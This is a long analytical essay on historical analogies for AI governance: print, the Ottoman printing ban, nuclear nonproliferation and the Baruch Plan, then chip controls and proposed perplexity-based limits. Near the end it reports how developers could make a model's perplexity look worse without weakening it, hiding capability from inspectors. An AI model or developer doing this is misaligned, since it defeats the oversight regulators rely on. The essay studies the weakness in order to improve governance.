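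Other witnesses describe reluctance without a ban. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, explicitly denied that printing was forbidden. He wrote that the Turks did not want to deprive copyists of their living. He put the number of copyists in Constantinople at 90,000, which is hard to believe. His account gives some support to what Al Olama says about calligraphers, but none to a decree of 1515 or to the advisers' conversation with the sultan.

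The slow growth of printing after it was permitted in 1727 is better evidence about the cause of the delay. If a ban alone had been holding printing back, it should have spread once it was allowed. But Müteferrika printed fewer than twenty titles before he died in the 1740s, and Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in Turkish and Arabic in the empire to the nineteenth century. Demand, religious taste or the copyists' trade must have mattered as well. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) argue that Ottoman rulers, who quickly adopted new weapons, waited almost three centuries to sanction printing in Turkish because it threatened the religious authorities on whom their legitimacy depended. If they are right, the lesson for AI is about governments that protect their allies, and it has little bearing on governments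 that worry about danger.

The last step in the argument, that a lack of presses caused Ottoman decline, fits the dates badly. Selim conquered Syria and Egypt in the two years after his supposed decree, and an Ottoman army besieged Vienna as late as 1683. The shortage of printed books may have hurt the empire in the long run, but the sequence of events doesn't show that it did.

Schwartz also asked why one unsupported sentence lasted so long. European writers used it to explain Ottoman inferiority, and nineteenth-century Ottoman reformers used it to argue for limiting the influence of religion. People who argue against AI regulation now have a similar use for it. They could have cited a documented ban from Europe instead. In January 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, Francis I of France forbade all printing on pain of death. He gave way within weeks, so the episode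 is evidence that such bans fail and cannot show the harm they do when they succeed.

### What print is supposed to teach about AI

Writers have drawn lessons from print for new technologies since long before the current AI boom, including James Dewar, who used it in 1998 to forecast the effects of the internet. Recent writers on AI draw at least four different lessons. Transformer, as already described, expects opponents of AI to fail as the Venetian scribe Filippo de Strata did. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) expects long upheaval before any stability, and advises governments to regulate AI's effects because they cannot control the technology. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put AI in the same family as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Each lesson needs a different claim about the past:

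| Lesson for AI | Who draws it | Historical claim it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents will fail | Transformer | People with the power to stop printing tried and failed |
| Upheaval comes long before stability | Brookings | Printing caused the upheavals that followed it |
| Restriction brings decline | Al Olama | A ban kept the press out, and the empire declined as a result |
| Institutions can temper a cultural technology | Farrell and colleagues | People changed print's effects by building institutions around it |

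The first claim is weak because hardly anyone powerful opposed printing, so its spread is poor evidence about what happens when powerful people oppose a technology. According to VoxEU, scribes, princes and the Church did not resist the spread of printing in its first fifty years, and guild rules did not cover it. De Strata did oppose it, but he seems to have been unusual. LeCun's remark about the Church has the same problem, since the Church was one of the printers' best customers.

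Popes tried to control what printers published. Leo X ruled in 1515 that no book could appear without the Church's approval, and Brookings treats this as a clumsy early example of regulating a technology's effects instead of the technology itself. The example is not encouraging, because Luther's protest began two years later and printers spread it across Germany without the pope's approval.

The claim about upheaval has more support. Rubin's results and the large number of pamphlets make it likely that print helped Protestantism spread. But the wars of religion also required princes with armies and quarrels of their own, and historians cannot tell how many of those wars would have happened without the press. A forecaster who uses print to predict decades of turmoil from AI therefore needs a separate reason to expect that AI will spread amid similar conflicts. A single case also provides almost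 no evidence about how long the turmoil would last.

The argument by Farrell and colleagues depends on the least disputed history. They point out that editors, peer review and libel laws tempered the effects of print, and that people had to work to create these safeguards. This is close to Johns's view, and Eisenstein could accept most of it. McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025) describes related research on early modern England, which found that people needed both money and a direct connection to the technology to influence the rules on printing. The research also found that broad participation was essential to prevent monopoly and censorship.

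The doubtful part of the cultural-technology argument is its account of AI. Farrell and colleagues say that large models summarise and reorganise what people have written, much as a price summarises what buyers and sellers know. They conclude that such models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them larger will not change this. But a model can be a cultural technology and, unlike a library catalogue, also act. The media scholar Jill Walker Rettberg describes the debate after an AI agent emailed an association of internet researchers to introduce itself. If AI systems increasingly carry out tasks by themselves, editors and libel laws will remain useful guides to handling what the systems write, but will be less useful for handling what they do.

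### Naming the property that carries the comparison

All these writers would have to be more specific under the framework that Qadri and colleagues propose. They first describe a technology in three parts: its site, the human activity in which it intervenes; its governing logic, the principle by which it organises that activity; and its mechanism, the physical or computational process that puts the principle into practice. They then distinguish structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices.

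The site matters because one machine can have different effects in different places. The telegraph shortened the time between an event and its report in the newspapers, and in commodity markets it helped create modern financial speculation. Someone who calls AI "the new telegraph" could mean either effect. The logic and the mechanism can also vary separately. A library card catalogue and a search engine work very differently, but both point the reader to a source. A language model is also used at this site, the search for information, but its logic is different because it produces an answer from statistical patterns across its training data.

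Qadri and colleagues conclude that language models lose provenance, the trail from a claim back to its source, because of how they are built. A model has already blended its sources by the time it answers. Letting it look up documents first restores part of the trail, but the user still reads a rewritten version. On this view, adding citations can't fully solve the problem, and regulators who care about provenance should require different designs, such as models that only search and summarise a fixed, checkable database.

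The framework's own example of a structural consequence is close to the claim that Johns disputes. In this example, the press made it possible to produce thousands of "perfectly identical" texts and so permanently eliminated the drift and error of hand copying. The copies were not perfectly identical, because printers mixed corrected and uncorrected sheets. The rest of the example combines two claims. The first, that a press prints many nearly identical sheets from one setting of type, is true and follows from the mechanism. The second is that the text stays the same from one edition to the next and that readers have reason to trust it. This depended on printers, authors and the law, so it is a contingent consequence by the framework's own definitions.

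The mistake does limited harm to the framework, since anyone can use the framework's categories to correct the example. But Qadri and colleagues offer no test for deciding which consequences are structural. One possible test is to look for cases in which the mechanism operated and the consequence did not follow. Galileo's pirated diagrams are one such case, because printing them did not produce a reliable text. For AI, the equivalent would be a language model that reliably traces its claims to their sources, which researchers can try to build.

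Whether error is classified as structural also affects policy. The wooden hand press changed little between Gutenberg's time and 1800, yet printed books became more trustworthy because people changed the institutions around it. A sixteenth-century regulator who had decided that error was structural might have demanded a different machine. Provenance may be harder to establish for AI, because a pirated book can be compared with the original, while a model's answer may have no single original. But that is a claim about how models work, which the history of print cannot settle.

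## Why few states built nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* lists five more since then: China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. That makes nine as of December 2026. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons they inherited in 1991.

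Dozens of other countries could build nuclear weapons but have not. The historical record is sounder here than for the stirrup or the Ottoman ban on printing, because hardly anyone disputes what happened. Political scientists disagree about why it happened, and have credited the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), American pressure, the difficulty of the work and a lack of interest.

### Was 25 ever likely?

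How much there is to explain depends on how many nuclear powers there would otherwise have been. Kennedy's figure of 25 is a poor guide to that, because he was arguing for a nuclear test ban and describing what might happen if such efforts failed. A secret Defense Department memorandum from the month before judged that about eight more countries would be able to build weapons within ten years, for a total of 12. Today's total of nine is 16 short of Kennedy's figure but only three short of the memorandum's.

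Even the lower figure counts countries that could build a bomb, whether or not they wanted one. Later forecasters also paid too little attention to what governments wanted. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, examined predictions that a chain of countries would soon build nuclear weapons and found that many ignored the research on why earlier governments had given up the idea. No new nuclear power has appeared in the 16 years since.

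Still, a warning can help prevent what it describes. If fears like Kennedy's led governments to negotiate the NPT, and the NPT worked, then his forecast may have been reasonable when he made it. Nobody can judge that without first settling what caused the restraint. Citing the gap between 25 and nine as proof that the treaty succeeded is therefore circular.

### The treaty and the states that signed it

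The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and, in return, can get help with civilian nuclear power. They must also admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five members that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise instead to negotiate towards disarmament. More than 190 countries have joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

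The timing fits the idea that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty worked. Six countries (counting Israel) built a bomb in the 23 years before 1968, and four (counting South Africa) in the 58 years since, so the annual rate fell by about three-quarters. None of the four tested a weapon while a member of the treaty. But the countries with the strongest reasons to build a bomb may have done so first, in which case the rate would have fallen without the treaty.

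In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to measure the treaty's effect more carefully. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their method. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year from its other characteristics, then matched country-years that were similar in this and other respects, except that only one of the countries had joined. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

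The obvious alternative explanation is selection. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states mostly keep to their treaties, but often because they write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The NPT raises a further problem because each government decides whether to join. If governments that never wanted a bomb were more willing to sign, members would behave better than non-members even if the treaty changed nothing.

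A hypothetical example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose that states keen on nuclear weapons pursue them in 10 percent of years and other states in 0.5 percent, and that joining the treaty changes neither rate. If 65 percent of non-members are keen but only 7 percent of members, non-members will pursue weapons in about 6.7 percent of years and members in about 1.2 percent, which almost exactly matches the published estimates.

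Fuhrmann and Lupu matched countries to remove differences like this. Selection could explain their whole result only if countries that looked alike in the data still differed this much in how keen they were to get nuclear weapons. Their own tests also suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. But governments tend to hide a wish for nuclear weapons. CSIS points out that states have good reason to appear uninterested, and that a new leader may regret a treaty his predecessor signed.

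Other statistical studies have produced conflicting results on the treaty's effect. Of 13 that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The 13 studies examine many of the same few weapons programmes, so they are not independent tests. Governments ran those programmes in secret, so researchers disagree about when some began and ended, and reclassifying a few cases can change a result. CSIS suggests that the question may be impossible to answer with the available data.

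Selection cannot be the full explanation, however. Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all joined the treaty, and CSIS lists all five as having worked covertly towards a bomb. If the treaty restrained them, it did so mainly by making their work easier to detect.

*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* notes that most assessments ask only whether new nuclear states have appeared, and looks instead at detection, where the record is mixed. Inspectors helped to expose North Korea's activities and documented Iran's, but they largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 and missed most of Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War. CSIS reports that Iraq had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a weapon. The programme was less advanced than this sounds, because Iraq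 had enriched hardly any of the uranium itself. Most of it was foreign fuel for research reactors, which inspectors already knew about. They did not know about the secret plants where Iraq was trying to make its own.

The IAEA, which had mainly checked that governments' declarations were correct, responded by also trying to check that they were complete. An Additional Protocol, approved in 1997, gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted it. These changes make it harder to speak of a single effect of the treaty, because a member in 1985 faced much weaker inspections than a member in 2005.

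### American pressure, failed projects and lack of desire

The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths since 1945 to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, among allies as well as enemies, and that scholars have underestimated this effort. Its methods included treaties, promises to defend allies, sanctions and threats of force. A promise of protection gives an ally less reason to want a bomb, and the United States can threaten to withdraw it if the ally starts building one.

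Gavin's argument explains American policy on nonproliferation, which standard theory does not. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), a later essay by Gavin, observes that the policy does not fit the belief of many strategists that nuclear weapons make large wars irrational. On that view, a few more weapons in the hands of friendly states should not have worried Washington much. But American pressure often failed. France built a bomb as an American ally, and Israel built one despite Kennedy's objections. In the 1980s the United States put its proxy war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan ahead of stopping Pakistan from building a bomb. Anyone who credits American pressure has to explain why it worked on some friendly states and not on others.

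The Soviet Union also wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. According to CSIS, China's first test in 1964 surprised both superpowers and led them to work together on the NPT. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled the treaty as collusion in which each superpower restrained its own allies. The model fits the Cold War, but the treaty outlasted it. France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

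Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, argues that one reason so few states have nuclear weapons is that many governments tried to build them and failed. In work published in 2012, including the book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he counted seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. The later projects did worse even though the science was better known by then, which Hymans blames on management. Many were run under dictators who bullied their scientists, set political deadlines and promoted loyal people over competent ones.

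Hymans's dividing line is awkward because the NPT took effect in 1970. After that, most governments that wanted a bomb had to work in secret, and during the 1970s the main suppliers of nuclear equipment agreed to restrict exports. Secrecy and export restrictions would both slow a project down. His numbers therefore fit the treaty explanation about as well as his own, and he has to rely on detailed histories of particular projects to distinguish the two explanations.

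The remaining explanation is that most governments never wanted nuclear weapons. In an earlier book (2006), Hymans argued that building a bomb is so momentous that only leaders with an unusual mixture of fear and national pride want to do it. A year later, Etel Solingen argued that governments which depended on trade and foreign investment had good reasons to avoid the cost and the isolation. Such explanations can become circular if the only evidence that a government did not want the bomb is that it did not build one. Solingen's version is easier to test because researchers can observe a country's economic strategy before they know what it decided about weapons.

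### Sweden, South Korea and Libya

Sweden is good evidence that a capable country can lose interest in nuclear weapons. It had a serious weapons research programme in the 1950s, and by the mid-1960s it probably could have built a bomb within a few years. As a neutral country, it had no American guarantee to lose. The governing Social Democrats were divided, many officers came to prefer spending the money on ordinary weapons, and the government had largely given up the idea before it signed the NPT in 1968. The United States may still have played some part, since it discouraged the programme and some Swedish planners assumed it would help them in a war.

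South Korea tried to build nuclear weapons but gave up under American pressure. President Park Chung-hee began a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country, and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, while the programme was under way. American officials then warned Park that he was putting the alliance at risk, and he cancelled the plant in January 1976. That threat seems to have mattered far more than the treaty, but a statistical study that simply compared members with non-members would tend to attribute his retreat to the treaty. The treaty did help, because Canada and the United States had pressed South Korea to ratify it, and ratification opened the country's nuclear plants to inspection.

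Libya had both the desire and the money to build a bomb. Muammar Qaddafi sought one from about 1970 and kept trying after ratifying the NPT in 1975. He eventually bought uranium enrichment equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. When Qaddafi abandoned the project in December 2003, much of the equipment was still in boxes. Sanctions and the seizure of a shipment of parts that autumn help explain why he stopped then. They do less to explain why three decades of effort had produced so little, and this lack of progress is better evidence for Hymans's argument.

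These cases rule out any single explanation for all countries. They also suggest that there may be no precise answer to how much of the restraint the treaty caused, since in South Korea the treaty and the American threat worked together. A reader might reasonably assign a probability of 0.7 to the treaty being one important cause and 0.2 to it being the main cause. The second estimate matters for anyone who argues that a treaty alone would control AI.

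### The regime after the war on Iran

Iran has put the system under greater strain than any case since North Korea. In June 2025, during a 12-day war, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were subject to IAEA inspection. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since.

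The inspectors have therefore lost track of Iran's most dangerous material. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) gives the stockpile as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent that weapons usually need. The head of the IAEA has said it could be enough for ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for about 17 months. They have never inspected another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. They were due to visit on the day the bombing began, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is increasingly worried about the site.

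The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Inspections had already been lost eight months earlier, but the war has made them harder to restore. In November Iran told the IAEA that it was committed to resuming inspections when conditions allowed, but would not discuss doing so while the American president was threatening further attacks. Since June 2025 inspectors have visited only one Iranian site, the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

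The dispute also contributed to the failure of the NPT's five-yearly review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on inspected Iranian sites. Without consensus, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document forward. It was the third conference in a row to fail, which he called "disastrous for this regime".

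Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each broke down over a single regional issue, and concludes that such meetings should not focus on regional disputes. No state left the treaty after the failures of 2015 and 2022, and delegates in 2026 still expressed general support for it. But the 2026 disagreement extended beyond Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and civilian nuclear power.

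An Iranian withdrawal from the NPT would be far more serious than a missing document. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on the debate in mid-November. On 23 November the Russian newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026), citing the Iranian news agency Fars, reported that the head of parliament's national security committee had said members were ready to pass a withdrawal law as soon as the country's leaders decided on it. The leaders had not announced such a decision.

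Both sides in the argument over causes can cite these events. Bombing put Iran's known enrichment plants out of action in days, which decades of diplomacy had not done, but the outside world lost its best information about the uranium as a result. Other governments may also notice that Iran, which belonged to the treaty and had no bomb, has been attacked twice, while nobody has attacked North Korea since it left the treaty and built one. If the treaty works partly because members believe they are safer without the bomb, the wars have weakened it, whether or not Iran ever builds one.

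### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, twenty-two years before the NPT, the United States presented a much more ambitious plan to the United Nations through Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his delegate. An international authority would control uranium mines and every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy the weapons, then set up controls. It abstained when Baruch's plan came to a vote that December, and the plan was effectively dead.

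Writers on AI disagree about why the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including a 2021 study of the plan by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe. They describe the years after the war as a rare period in which powerful people seriously considered giving up a monopoly and avoiding an arms race. In their account, support for international control faded because of the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the plan's terms. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to secure American dominance, and that rivals will see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead as a similar attempt.

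The order of the steps strongly supports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument, because each government wanted the other to take the risk during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and halted its own work while the United States still had bombs. Even if the Americans had later given them up, they would still have known how to build more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

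Zaidi's later history of such schemes adds some support for the suspicious reading. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts that people in the 1930s also wanted to put military aviation under international control, and that many of their plans for a world air force relied on their own country's aircraft flying under an international flag. People can sincerely want international control and still design it to suit themselves, so the plan may have been a real offer that also favoured the United States.

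The Soviet record suggests that Baruch's offer had little chance of success. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and his scientists tested a weapon in 1949. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was ready to take the risks the other required, which seems the most likely explanation. If he was right, fairer terms might have made the offer more respectable without making it succeed, and an AI strategist should not assume that a better-drafted plan would have been enough in 1946.

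Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping others out. On this view, the United States and China are unlikely to reach a broad agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like. The argument is plausible, but it rests on one failure in 1946 and one success in 1968, and much else changed in between. The NPT also required far less of the superpowers, since both kept their weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more modest lesson that needs less evidence. The 1946 episode shows that a shocking new technology can briefly lead governments to discuss proposals they would normally dismiss, though it does not show how often they accept them.

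### What each explanation recommends for AI

People who cite the small number of nuclear states usually do so to support a treaty, often with an inspectorate like the IAEA. But the rival explanations point to different policies:

| Main reason for restraint | What it would recommend for AI |
|---|---|
| The treaty constrained its members | Negotiate binding limits with inspections, and bring states in before they want what the limits forbid |
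| States that did not want the bomb were readier to sign | Change what governments want first, and do not count signatures as progress |
| American guarantees and coercion | Offer allies protection and access to AI in return for restraint, and threaten to withdraw both |
| Building a bomb was difficult | Keep the hardest inputs scarce, for example through controls on advanced chips |
| Most governments lacked the desire | Persuade governments that they can be safe and respected without the most dangerous systems |

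Some of these policies work well together. South Korea's retreat suggests that a treaty is more useful when a powerful state is willing to enforce it, and that threats are more useful when inspectors can check whether they have worked. Other policies can conflict. A government that believes coercion kept states from building nuclear weapons may favour sabotaging or bombing a rival's facilities, as Israel and the United States did in Iran, and so lose the inspections a treaty depends on.

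The policies also differ in how long they are meant to last. Hymans's evidence is mostly about delay, since Pakistan and North Korea eventually succeeded. If difficulty was the main reason for restraint, controls on chips would gain time, and a government would need a plan for using it. Lack of desire could last much longer, but it is the hardest condition to reproduce. Most governments in the 1960s could do without a bomb and lose little, whereas governments today want AI for their economies as well as their armies. A campaign to reduce that desire would have to target particular uses or levels of capability, because few governments will agree to do without AI altogether.

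## Which nuclear lessons carry over to AI

Nuclear history can be accurate and correctly explained but still be a poor guide to AI, because a method that works on uranium may not work on software. This is a problem with the transfer, the third link between a precedent and AI. In 2025, Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works that drew lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, which he found by searching academic databases and the wider web and then following up reference lists. The works address four problems: how to govern a powerful technology in its early years, how rival states can avoid disaster, which international institutions to build, and how to regulate safety at home.

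Critics usually object that AI and nuclear technology are too different. AI has uses across the whole economy, much of it is software, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its danger. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that scholars often use the nuclear comparison in ways that don't require a close resemblance. They use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to warn against approaches that failed, and to make bold proposals respectable by pointing out that serious people once made similar ones.

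The review cannot show how often the comparison is useful, because Hatz excluded work that made no recommendations about AI. A scholar who studied nuclear history and found no lessons for AI would probably not be among the 43.

### If the history is wrong

Hatz's defence answers doubts about whether nuclear lessons transfer to AI, but some of these uses, especially warnings, still depend on getting the history right. If Stalin would have refused any terms, the Baruch Plan doesn't support Boudreaux and colleagues' warning about AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. Other warnings in the review barely need history. For example, the claim that inspectors would struggle to monitor software depends on how software works rather than on the IAEA's history.

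It takes much less historical evidence to justify discussing a bold proposal than to show that it would work. Some scholars have suggested international control of advanced AI, reviving the idea behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the American study from which Baruch's plan grew. Senior officials seriously considered that idea in 1946, which is enough of a precedent for discussing it again. The reasons it failed matter only for judging whether it would work.

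A concept can be useful even if the history behind it is wrong. In a 2022 model that Hatz describes, Stafford and colleagues combined the security dilemma of an arms race with features of a patent race. They found that spending on safety can increase total risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Because this result follows from the model's assumptions, it doesn't depend on what happened in the Cold War.

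The concept of deterrence can support different AI policies. Baum and colleagues (2022) use it to argue that threats of retaliation could protect AI infrastructure from attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) use it to argue that the infrastructure should remain vulnerable, so that nobody dares to race for dominance. Choosing between these policies requires examining how each threat would work.

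### Chips and enriched uranium

The most developed comparison likens advanced chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can easily share them. Chips are physical, so a government can deny them to someone. They can also be counted, and a few companies dominate several steps of their production. Training a leading model can take thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power, which makes the work hard to hide.

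The comparison is good for some of these properties and poor for others:

| | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Few states can enrich uranium | Few companies can make the most advanced chips |
| Detection | The material is radioactive | Large data centres are conspicuous, but single chips are not |
| Amount needed | About 25 kg for a bomb | Falls as training methods improve |
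| Making another copy | Takes another 25 kg | Takes chips to run the copy, but no new training |

The last row shows the most serious difference. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains that file can copy the model. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials, with models, which spread easily once someone releases the weights. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, in their discussion of uranium, acknowledge that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel. Chip controls still help somewhat after a leak, because a thief needs a lot of hardware to run thousands of copies, but they do little against someone who needs only one copy.

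The amount of computing needed also changes. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, a rule his successor revoked. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese AI publication 机器之心 reported his remarks in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A regulator who still used the 2023 threshold and counted only single training runs would have missed most of the 2026 Claude models. The IAEA has never had this problem with uranium, because a bomb needs roughly as much of it now as it did in 1970.

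A regulator can lower the threshold, but then the rules cover more people every year. This problem is central to *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After six years it costs about $1.4 million, and a government that still wants to keep it from terrorists must watch thousands of organisations. Toner argues that this would require intrusive surveillance and concentrate power in whoever carried it out. She would rather prepare defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders, and software firms could fix weaknesses before more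 people had the tools to find them.

The best answer to Toner is that some defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. If a country needs ten years to prepare for engineered diseases and the capability to make them becomes cheap in three, adaptation alone will leave it exposed for seven years. Restricting access to a model's weights might extend the buffer, though not forever. Nuclear nonproliferation also delayed several countries without stopping them permanently, so people who defend nonproliferation for AI need not promise more than delay.

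Toner's case is therefore strongest against permanent controls on whole classes of AI, and weaker against guarding a few models for a few years. Its strength also depends on the threat, because delay is more useful against disease than against most cyberattacks. Software companies can release a fix in days, while a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

### What would inspectors count?

In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would eventually need something like the IAEA. Hatz found that scholars discuss this model often and criticise it heavily. They doubt that inspectors could keep up with software that changes so fast, and they point out that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules.

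The agency's basic method is bookkeeping. For each part of a nuclear plant, inspectors calculate

M = B + R − S − E

where B is the stock of material at the start of a period, R what the plant received or produced, S what it shipped or used up, and E the stock measured at the end. M is the material unaccounted for. Measurements are never exact, so M is rarely zero, but a large value may mean that someone has diverted material.

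Inspectors can account for chips the way they account for nuclear material. A data centre that starts with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000 should have 115,000 left. This method fails for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that if inspectors focused on hardware and prepared their methods in advance, they could reduce the difficulty of verification to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. That seems right for finding out who could train a powerful model, but inspectors can't tell from a chip count how capable the resulting model is. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI.

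OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in late 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has N pieces, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came in position i, then

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a better model would score lower. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough.

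Altman and Brockman took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their plan, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Nuclear safety regulators already put the same burden of proof on operators, and this part of the nuclear model needs no international agency. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

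Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit, including that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reports from Kaplan's post that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

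OpenAI's own perplexity figures support Kaplan here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. An inspector who relied on perplexity would have reported almost no progress over a period in which models learned to reason through long problems.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. A subtler change would also work. Suppose a model gives every correct piece of text a probability of one half, but its makers push one piece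 in a hundred down to one in a trillion. Its perplexity rises from 2 to about 2.6, though it may be just as useful for most tasks. Enriched uranium is different because a government can hide it but cannot make it test as less enriched and still use it in the same bomb.

Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors trying to catch such tricks would have to read a company's training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. The algorithms and datasets are among a company's most valuable secrets, so these inspections would be more intrusive than counting chips. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as a start that developers could improve.

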